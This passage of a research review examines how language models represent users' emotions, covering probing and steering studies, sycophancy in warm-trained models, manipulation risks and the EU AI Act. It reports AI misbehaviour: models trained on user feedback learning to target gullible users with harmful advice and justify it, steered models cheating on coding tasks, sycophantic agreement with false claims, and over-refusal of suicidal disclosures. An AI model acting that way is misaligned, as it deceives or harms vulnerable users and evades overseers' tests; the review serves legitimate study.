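Some of this may be an artefact, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues and may have written the more natural pairs of emotions more convincingly. But if the result is even partly right, the user's emotion and the model's reaction to it overlap in the vectors that researchers designed to separate the two speakers. A high reading for "the user is angry" could then partly reflect that the model is about to apologise.

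### The search for a standing record of mood

People usually stay sad for a while after bad news, even when the conversation moves on, and the team looked for an equivalent in the model. They began with 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions and are each mentioned again later. When a word such as "her" refers back to the calm person, the reading for "calm" is low in the model's early layers and rises in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low. The model has connected each emotion with the right person and retrieves it when that person is mentioned again.

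This shows retrieval. If the model kept a constant record, the reading would also stay high between mentions. To look for such a record, the team wrote scenarios that state a character's emotion at the start. The character then shows the emotion, hides it, chats about a neutral topic, writes a story with a different mood, or discusses other people. The team trained one classifier on all of these scenarios to identify the character's emotion from the model's activations during that character's turns. Random guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7% of the time.

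The team concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data. On held-out examples, it was right 71% of the time when the character showed the emotion, 76% when the character hid it or wrote a story, 83% when the character discussed others, and 39% on neutral topics. But when the team ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, even the highest scores were very low, and the passages that received them had little discernible emotional content.

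The differences between the scenarios support the same conclusion. The classifier did worst in the neutral-topic scenario, where the dialogues already existed and the team generated only the introduction stating the character's emotion. The wording of these dialogues could therefore reveal the least about the emotion. The classifier still did well above chance, though perhaps only because the model could get the emotion from the introduction.

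A model can probably do without a standing record of the user's mood because it can look back at earlier text. For every token, a transformer stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it can use through attention when processing later tokens. Information about a user's distress can therefore stay with the tokens that disclosed it until it becomes useful. If the person facing eviction goes on to ask how to format a CV, the reading for "desperate" might be low throughout the advice on fonts and margins, and rise again when the text returns to the rent. Earlier context can still affect how the model represents later words, as in the anniversary-party test, but the team failed to find a direction that carries a particular person's mood at every token, whatever the subject.

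This negative result comes from one model and from methods designed to detect information in fairly simple forms. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that a constant record might exist in a more complex, nonlinear form. In practice, though, a low reading at one token is poor evidence that the model has no information about the user's mood.

### Evidence from open models

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) ran the largest test of this kind outside Anthropic. They assembled about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments and sorted them into six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) plus neutral. They then trained probes on models from the Qwen3 and LLaMA 3 families and compared the probes with asking each model to name the emotion.

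The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, but the gap was much smaller in the larger models. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe was right 71.7% of the time and the model's own answer 51.0%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 80.6% and 78.7%, and for LLaMA3.1-8B they were 77.2% and 76.8%. Small models seem to contain information about emotion that doesn't appear in their answers, while at 8 billion parameters most of it does.

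"Right" here means matching the labels supplied by another model, Qwen3-32B. Each probe learned from a huge number of labelled examples, while the models answering the question had none, so part of the gap may come from the probes' practice at predicting Qwen3-32B's labels. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Zhang and Zhong give "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as an example of sadness. Fewer than half of the texts with an emotional label are unaltered human writing. Qwen3-32B produced the rest by rewriting neutral comments to add a feeling or by inventing new comments, which probably made the emotions easier to recognise.

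In the study, probes at layer 0, before the model has processed anything, scored 14.3%, which is chance for seven categories. They could do no better because they read only the last token, which at layer 0 contains nothing about the words before it. In these tests, that token is part of the chat formatting and is the same for every message. By a quarter of the way through the network, the probes reached 64% in Qwen3-4B and 74% in LLaMA 3.2-3B. This gain overstates how much of the information the model's processing produces, because a baseline that used all the words of the message would surely score much higher than 14%.

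Zhang and Zhong also had two of the models reply to the messages. A probe on the models' activations could still identify the user's original emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, and joy and surprise faded much sooner.

This result has more modest explanations than the standing record that the Anthropic team failed to find. The model could be repeatedly retrieving the emotion from the user's message. Or the probe could be picking up clues in the reply, since a soothing answer suggests an upset user. Qwen3-4B answered angry messages in an angry tone only 18% of the time, so the replies didn't simply echo the user's mood, but apologies and reassurance also reveal the user's anger. The study didn't include a classifier given only the words of the reply, which it would have needed to rule out such clues as the explanation.

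A further drawback of asking a model about emotion is that the question changes the model's activations. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, over 100 ten-turn conversations each. They built probes for four states of the model itself, including happy versus sad, and at every turn asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. The question moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the previous response. The ratings matched the probe's reading after the question much better than its reading before.

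The researchers also asked the models how the user seemed, and the ratings differed little from those the models gave for themselves. So when one of these models rates how happy the user is, it may be giving roughly its own rating. The probes measure the model's state, not its view of the user, so the experiment can't show whether a separate view of the user exists, but it does show that asking for a numerical rating is a bad way to find out.

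The closest replication of the Anthropic study is *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* by van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), who extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200. At the best layer, the main axis of the vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to Claude's 0.81. Correlations for arousal were weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. They reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's.

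Valence also appeared at different depths in the two models. In Apertus, it was absent from the first half of the layers and then emerged quite suddenly. In Gemma, it peaked before the middle and then faded, so a layer two-thirds of the way through, which worked for Claude, would be a poor choice for Gemma.

The replication makes it unlikely that emotion vectors are unique to Claude, but it covers the part of the original study that static word embeddings can most easily reproduce. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't steer the models or examine different speakers. The findings most relevant to users, including the separate directions for the present speaker's and the other speaker's emotions, still come only from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

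There is also some evidence, from a different task, on whether open models use their emotion directions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models, using comments written by people. Readings along those directions could distinguish positive tweets from negative ones with 89% and 91% accuracy. The study then removed the directions and measured how much worse the models became at the same task.

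Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by more than nine percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one. But the emotion directions account for much more of the activations, so the comparison was unfair. When Khan and colleagues made the two changes equal in size, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and 1.1 points more in the larger. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Either these models rely only slightly on the emotion directions to judge a text's tone, or they have the same information elsewhere, as with the sentiment neuron. Steering has had much larger effects in Claude, including on how much it flatters users, but that concerns the emotion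 behind Claude's reply rather than the user's emotion.

### What users show and what they feel

All of these experiments study emotion as it appears in text. None of them compared the model's activations with users' own reports of how they felt. The emotion labels for the stories came from the prompts, and the labels for the Reddit data came from Qwen3-32B. A user who wrote cheerfully while in despair would be labeled cheerful.

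Claude has some representation of feelings that people don't express. While looking for a persistent representation of mood, Sofroniew and colleagues built vectors from dialogues in which a character has one emotion and displays another. In one dialogue, a character who was passed over for promotion and is privately desperate about medical bills calmly tells a colleague that the person promoted was a good choice. These vectors respond when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express. The anger vector is active when people insist that they aren't angry in situations where they might well be, and the desperation vector is active when somebody dismisses a worried question with "it's just family stuff".

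The team calls these emotion deflection vectors because they seem to represent hiding an emotion rather than the emotion itself. They have little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. When the team steered the model with the deflection vector for sadness, a grieving character said, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." The vectors for positive emotions were harder to interpret. These findings depend on context that makes the hidden feeling plausible, which a two-line message to a chatbot may not provide.

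In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models' answers to 480 items written by experts, in English and Chinese. All nine did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones in both languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | Apparent, English | Hidden, English | Apparent, Chinese | Hidden, Chinese |
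|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 31.9 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7 | 38.3 | 67.3 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2 | 33.3 | 67.0 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9 | 25.8 | 61.5 | 51.1 |

Gemini had the best score for hidden emotion in English, at 38.3%. A team in China made the test, so the English versions may have lost some cues, which would lower the English scores. The models often mistook restrained resistance for hurt. In one example, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague asks whether there are any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the colleague's feeling as grievance, while the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction.

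In a further task, models rated the severity of a psychological crisis on five levels. GPT-5 was right 64% of the time in English and 73% in Chinese, while GLM-4.5 was right 34% of the time in Chinese. When the signals conflicted, most models rated the crisis as more severe than it was. Several, for example, gave a raised risk rating to a user who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. The models all date from 2025, and current ones may well do better, but the gap between apparent and hidden emotion is too consistent to be explained by one developer's training.

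In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B on 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words, all written by GPT-4o. The model named the exact word only 15.2% of the time, but it chose the right one of six broad categories 87.1% of the time. The second figure is the fairer measure because many of the 135 words are near-synonyms. The errors may also depend on who the person is.

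Okawa and colleagues then had the model judge the same scenarios from the viewpoint of different groups, by adding phrases such as "As a woman, I think". Accuracy was lower for female, Black, low-income and less educated personas than for male, white, high-income and highly educated ones. The mistakes also followed stereotypes. The model tended to mislabel negative emotions as shame for Asian personas and as guilt for Hindu personas. For physically disabled personas, it wrongly labelled 26.5% of all scenarios as frustration.

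Combining attributes made some of the errors worse. The model often mistook sadness for anger with personas of low-income Black men and women, and its accuracy on anger was 76.2% and 75.3% for them, compared with 80.7% and 80.9% for low-income white men and women. Its accuracy on fear was about 47% for low-income Black and white women, and 53% to 57% for the other combinations.

The model was predicting how a member of a group would label a situation, without reading a message from that person. These figures therefore don't measure how often a chatbot misjudges, say, a Black user's sadness. The study does show that the model associates particular emotions with particular groups, which could affect how it reads a user whose group it has inferred.

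Okawa and colleagues also gave 135 of the scenarios to 60 people, and some of the model's patterns matched theirs. Black participants, like Black personas, were more likely to interpret fear as anger, and women, like female personas, were more likely to interpret anger as fear. These differences were larger among the people than in the model. But only 16 participants were Black and two were Asian, so the comparison provides little evidence about Black people and can't be used to test the finding about shame.

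## Does the inferred emotion change the model's answers, and could it serve manipulation?

Training a chatbot to sound warm makes it less accurate, and the loss is largest when the user sounds sad. A user's apparent emotion can therefore affect the substance of an answer as well as its tone. It is less clear whether the effect comes from the model's internal representation of the user or only from the words in the message, and whether a company could use it to manipulate users.

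### Models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in real conversations with people to be more empathetic, informal and validating, while trying to keep the content the same. The training set had only 3,667 pairs of messages, according to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

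The original and warm versions then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher in medicine. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's web page of the same title (2026), most models explain that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might start by calling coughing "an interesting response".

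The team then gave each question an extra sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot, or how much was at stake. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

| What the message added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
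| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference only | 5.24 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so sadness accounts for most of the emotional effect. The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals also widened to 11 percentage points when users stated a wrong answer they believed, and to 12.1 points when they expressed an emotion as well. In the study's illustration, a user who feels down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm one offers sympathy and then agrees.

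To check whether any retraining would damage a model, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without retraining them, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

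This is strong evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence about how a user's sadness affects an ordinary chatbot's accuracy, because the extra 4.5 points are an increase in the gap between the warm and original models. The researchers suggest that people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and that models may learn the two habits together from human text. If so, a phrase like "feeling down" might trigger both habits regardless of what the model's activations contain about the user.

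### Steering the emotion of the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without retraining it, by steering it with the emotion vectors they had built from stories. They tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, using prompts in which users make very unlikely claims. One user says they painted a flood six months before it happened and are now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explains coincidence and selective memory, proposes sealing a dated painting in front of a witness, and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety.

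When the team added the "loving" vector, scaled to a tenth of the activations' typical size, Claude called the paintings "a profound gift" and recommended painting hopeful subjects. Subtracting it made Claude reject the claim more bluntly than usual. Subtracting the "calm" vector made Claude swear at the user, tell them they were having a mental breakdown, and demand that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

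Across the whole test, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy. Subtracting them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher, so subtraction alone is not a good remedy, at least for someone as frightened as the painter.

These experiments keep the painter's message the same and steer the emotion behind Claude's reply, not Claude's representation of the user. Two studies of open models also steer the reply. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found a middle layer where steering changes how empathetic three models' replies are. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) achieved only partial control. Steering along its direction for emotional resonance raised a Qwen model's score by 0.29, about a quarter of the naturally occurring gap.

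### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have changed a model's representation of the user's feelings, kept the message the same, and measured the effect on how the model treats the user. Such an experiment could measure whether the facts stay right, whether the advice becomes more cautious, and whether the model mentions sources of help. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reads users' emotions from a model's activations, but leaves steering (changing the representation) and ablation (removing it) to future work.

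Two experiments come close to testing whether the inferred emotion changes the model's answers. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with their "other speaker" vectors, it reassured a user who had only said hello. This suggests that a representation of the other person's fear can change the reply, but the team was exploring the vectors and didn't measure accuracy or the quality of advice. Holmov and colleagues did measure how the model treated users in their test of refusals, but they changed the user's inferred intent, not an emotion.

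The missing experiment would also be hard to interpret, because the other-speaker vectors seem to include the model's own reaction. Subtracting the vector for a user's fear might also reduce the model's tendency to respond soothingly.

There is good evidence that models can treat sad users differently, but it is only plausible that an internal representation of sadness is the reason. The user gets the same reply either way. However, monitoring or editing that representation may not prevent this if the behaviour has another cause.

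### When does adaptation become manipulation?

A reply manipulates a user if it uses their emotional state to influence what they believe or do in a way they would reject if they knew what the model had inferred, how the reply used that inference, and whose interests the reply served.

Suppose a chatbot answers the eviction message by putting the court deadline first, keeping its sentences short, and giving the number of a tenants' advice line. If it explained that it did this because the writer seemed desperate, the writer would probably be grateful or indifferent. Now suppose a lender runs the chatbot, and it responds to the same desperation by offering a high-interest loan available only tonight. If it honestly explained that it did this because desperate people are less likely to compare offers, the writer would probably turn the loan down.

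Users may like a reply at first but not endorse it later. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour. One person, writing as a mental health professional, defended ChatGPT's affirming style. Another, convinced by the flattery that a project would succeed, was presumably pleased with the replies at first, but felt foolish for trusting them after learning more.

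A user's rejection of a reply at the time isn't decisive either. Someone in a suicidal crisis may not want to hear about a helpline but may be glad of it a week later. This leaves the test open to abuse, because anyone can claim that a user would agree eventually. Asking people afterwards, with a full explanation, is more reliable than having a company guess what they would say.

The test applies to the method of influence, not its result. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI conversations tailored to each person reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. Someone who believed a conspiracy theory might not have wanted to change their mind, but could still accept that answering their reasons with evidence was a fair way to persuade them.

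On this definition, a reply can be manipulative without anyone intending it. The warm model that agrees the Earth is flat would count as manipulative, since few people want to be comforted with a false answer. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent would call this sycophancy and call only the lender manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) avoids some of this dispute by separately measuring how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The EU's ban on manipulative AI has its own legal test.

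### The argument that emotion inference leads to manipulation

The worry about manipulation rests on four premises.

1. The model infers from the conversation that a user is vulnerable.
2. Training or business incentives reward exploiting that vulnerability.
3. The model learns to answer vulnerable users differently.
4. Those users come to harm and can't see why.

There is some evidence for each of these, but it comes from different systems, and no study shows all four in one chatbot that people actually use.

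### Can a model tell who is vulnerable?

Models can often recognise distress that users express, but they do worse when users hide it. Claude also notices some indirect signs. In one test transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, a user strung together technical phrases that made no sense. In its written reasoning, Claude considered that the user might be experiencing "some form of confusion or disorganized thinking" and planned a patient answer.

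Models overlook some other vulnerable users. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), models responded less safely to distress that came with delusional beliefs than to distress alone. At the critical stage, the delusional messages contained at least as many words about suicide, depression and similar problems, so vocabulary doesn't explain the difference. The models apparently failed to recognise a crisis when the user described it in delusional terms, which would make them less likely to exploit the crisis but also unable to help with it.

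A model may be able to exploit users without representing them accurately. Any clue that distinguishes users who reward bad answers from those who don't would be enough, even if the model has nothing like a concept of vulnerability.

### Who gains from exploiting it?

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that nearly half of such apps' replies to a user's goodbye contained socially manipulative language, such as appeals to guilt or fear of missing out. In a separate experiment, compared with a neutral farewell, these tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages and stay up to five times longer.

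That is good evidence that manipulative replies are common in these apps and prolong use, but it doesn't show that the apps were responding to users' emotions. The user's farewell triggered the replies, and a program that answered every farewell with a guilt-inducing message could produce the same results without inferring any emotion. The behaviour also isn't inevitable, since Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, showed no sign of it.

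Developers have an incentive too, because they can train models on feedback from their own users. A thumbs-up is free to collect, and companies want to keep their users satisfied. But people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.

A model may resist an openly stated incentive. In another transcript from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user describes young, lower-income players of a mobile game who spend heavily on its chance-based features, and asks how to "maximize engagement" with them. Claude identifies this in its reasoning as exploiting vulnerable people, and refuses. But an incentive that acts through training can change the model's tendency to refuse.

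### Learning to target susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that training can produce this kind of targeting. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, the simulated users approved or disapproved of the model's answers. The researchers then trained the model to give more answers like those the users approved of and fewer like the rest.

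In a setting modelled on therapy, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved when the chatbot supported them. Before training, the chatbot almost never supported them. After a few rounds of training it encouraged them, and the encouragement became more extreme as training went on.

Real users aren't all like that, so the team then made only a small share of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and gave harmful answers only to them.

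Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98% approval, and encouraging everyone earns 2%. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving the rest sound advice earns 100%. Training rewards this gain over honest advice, even though it is only two percentage points.

The clues came from background information about each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The exact clue didn't matter much, and the result held when the model had no indication that the gameable users were gullible. However, the clues described character traits, not passing emotions. The experiment makes it plausible that a model could learn to target sadness in the same way, but it didn't test that.

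Adding ordinary safety training did little to prevent the problem, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in a setting where the chatbot booked tickets, it learned to talk people out of the trip instead of lying that a failed booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter. For example, it questioned whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

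Standard tests didn't reveal the targeting either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. This makes sense because a general test is unlikely to include the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

When a model trained with 10% gameable users wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. So a model's account of what a user would want is poor evidence that the user would endorse its reply.

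All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what to reward, so the results don't measure how often targeting arises in practice. They do show that it can arise without anyone designing it. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of Llama.

### Does tailoring make AI more persuasive?

The argument is much weaker if knowing about a person barely helps an AI influence them. In the largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that this knowledge had a small effect. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They gave some models information about the person, such as age, political views and reasons for their current opinion, and used it in prompts, in training, or in choosing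 the most persuasive reply.

On average, information about the person moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of using it added more than one point. Prompting the model to use facts and evidence had a larger effect, raising the total shift from 8.34 points to 10.60. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points, so information about the person added about as much as one and a half extra claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For political persuasion, at least, misleading information seems a bigger danger than tailoring arguments to the person.

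Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A model that misreads someone's mood might similarly be less persuasive than one that ignores it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier evidence that personalisation works on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones. Evidence was scarce for a long time, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had personalised the messages.

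These averages are not enough to dismiss the worry about manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's attitudes and demographic facts, but not how they felt at the time. A small average is also compatible with a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and no one else, the average would be 0.43 points. There is no evidence that the effect was distributed this way, but the argument about manipulation is mainly about such a minority.

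*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of momentary feelings. In this experiment, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets talked with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through the experiment.

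Before they knew about the sensing, participants rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Over the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. These differences are large, but the study was very small.

It isn't clear that the body signals caused them. The sensing chatbot also had extra instructions, and it made more statements and asked fewer questions, so greater assertiveness may explain them instead. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of comparisons when the model had both the signals and the instructions, 15.1% with only the instructions, and 2.8% with only the signals. These results don't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate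 would have been a useful control.

### Harm that the user can't see

Telling people about the sensing changed their ratings more clearly than their behaviour. Wei and colleagues found that the sensing chatbot's lead in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but they found no clear change in how far it moved opinions. Participants were always told halfway through, so tiredness or practice could have contributed. One participant knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

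A general warning may still be worth giving. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation helps people resist persuasion. But users can't learn from a general warning what the model has inferred about them or which of its sentences depend on that inference.

An emotion's influence may also be hard to see in the reply. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "desperate" in impossible coding tasks, it cheated far more often, with no clear sign of desperation in what it wrote. The experiment concerned the model's own emotion-like state, but a reply that exploits a user's emotion could look just as ordinary.

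There is less evidence of actual harm. Staying longer in a companion app isn't necessarily harmful, and the harmful advice in the Williams experiment went to simulated users. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study in which giving a chatbot access to past conversations had no measurable effect on people's social and emotional health. It did make people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend, which could make them easier to influence, but *Tailored to you* doesn't report that it did.

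### Using the same inference to help

A model that can't recognise a user's distress can't respond to it by comforting them, slowing down, or suggesting where to find help. The information that would let the lender's chatbot time its approach would also let a better chatbot put the court deadline first. Removing that information would therefore harm some users, particularly those who never say directly that they are in trouble.

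An assistant can comfort a user and still be accurate. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark that tries to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy, presents an assistant that recognises the emotional impact a user describes without automatically accepting the user's account of other people's motives. If someone is upset because a colleague ignored them, the assistant can say that this sounds painful without agreeing that the colleague did it on purpose.

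Recognising distress does not guarantee a safe reply, though. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. On posts from a Reddit support forum, 17.8% to 63.9% of replies, depending on the model, had at least one fault that could put the person at risk. The most common problem was failing to attend to what the person had said. Some models also refused to engage. Phi-4-mini did so most often, for 20.9% to 28.4% of posts, depending on the collection the posts came from.

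The models may have refused these disclosures because they handled a person's distress much as they handle a request for dangerous instructions. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones. They used no examples about suicide to find it, but it also predicted which disclosures the models would refuse. Removing the direction from two models made them refuse less, but in several cases it made the replies riskier.

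Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts had a similar result. They engaged more, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes worse. A protocol written with clinicians consistently reduced both refusals and risky replies. It instructed the models to acknowledge the disclosure, check whether the person was safe, and connect them with support. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, scored the replies, so the results don't show how people in crisis would have fared.

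## Is this emotion recognition under the EU AI Act?

A chatbot that infers from typed words that its user is desperate is almost certainly not an "emotion recognition system" under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and typed text isn't biometric data. If the chatbot processes the user's voice or image, the answer is much less settled, because it depends on what counts as the system's purpose.

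Under Article 3(39) of the Act, an AI system counts as emotion recognition only if it exists "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions and does so "on the basis of their biometric data". The main guide to this definition is the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025). The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains it slightly more fully. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means.

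### Does the model infer an emotion?

A chatbot easily qualifies as an AI system, which Article 3(1) defines broadly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or content. The model's activations don't qualify on their own, because they are only a step towards an output. The legal question therefore covers the whole product, including whatever the model represents about the user. A company can't avoid this question by splitting the product into parts, because the European Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

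The Commission distinguishes between identifying an emotion, which means matching biometric data to a pre-programmed emotion, and inferring one, which means deducing it through processes such as machine learning. A language model that has learned to tell desperate writers from calm ones fits the description of inferring fairly well. The definition doesn't require the system to show anyone the result. One of the Commission's examples, a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, counts even if only the wearer sees the readings. None of the examples covers a representation that nobody reads.

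The definition concerns a person's emotions, so it matters whether a representation describes the user's feelings. In the painkiller test by Sofroniew and colleagues, the reading for "terrified" went up although the user felt great. A provider could argue that a representation like this describes the situation, or the reply the model is about to give, rather than the user's feelings. It couldn't argue that the inference falls outside the definition because it's often wrong. Recital 44 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives limited reliability as a reason for concern about these systems.

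The meaning of "emotions" is fairly clear. Recital 18 lists happiness, sadness, anger, shame and several others. Desperation isn't on the list, but the European Commission treats the list as examples and wants the term read broadly. Anger still counts as an emotion if it is called an "attitude". Pain and fatigue don't count because they are physical states. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, doesn't count either unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A voice assistant that detects whispering therefore isn't inferring an emotion unless it concludes, for example, that the speaker is afraid.

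"Intentions" are harder to define. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that nothing in the recital's list is clearly an intention. The term could matter a good deal for chatbots, because what a model infers about a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request. An assistant designed to judge from a caller's tone whether the caller meant harm could be an emotion recognition system even if it inferred no emotion.

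### Why typed text falls outside

Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" and relates to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". Its examples are facial images and fingerprints.

On a literal reading, the Act's definition of biometric data could cover the activations a model computes from typed text. Writing is behaviour, and people write in characteristic ways, which is why models can identify some authors from style alone. A user's choice of words could therefore be a behavioural characteristic, and turning a message into two million numbers is surely technical processing.

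The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines connect behavioural biometrics with movements, gestures and motor skills, such as how a person walks or how their fingers touch a keyboard. Under this reading, a system that infers emotions from how someone types uses biometric data, but a system that infers them from what the person wrote does not. If the person facing eviction paused for a long time before typing "eviction notice", the pause could be biometric data, but the words would not be.

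In the 2026 draft, the European Commission repeats the example about text and also excludes stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style. This removes the best argument for including text, because style is the part of writing most like a fingerprint.

The example in both documents is a system that analyses text "to define the style or the tone of a certain article", which is different from judging the feelings of somebody typing to a chatbot. But the underlying reason, that the content of a text isn't a bodily movement, applies just as well to a chat message. Under the draft, language-based AI companions aren't specifically high-risk, but they could be if their provider intends them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. This distinction would make little sense if inferring emotions from typed conversation already counted as emotion recognition.

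Taken literally, one passage in the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines would make text-based emotion recognition systems high-risk too. Just after saying that systems outside workplaces and education are high-risk, the Commission discusses emotion recognition systems that companies use on customers, "whether based on biometric data or not". This seems to be loose drafting, because it contradicts both the Act's definition and the Commission's own list of systems that are out of scope.

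The Commission and the Future of Privacy Forum also disagree about how far the biometric category extends. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition has no such condition, so the Commission reads it more broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that Recital 14 of the Act calls for interpreting the definition in light of the GDPR. If a court agreed, some systems that read faces or voices but cannot identify anyone might fall outside the definition. Typed text falls outside it on either reading.

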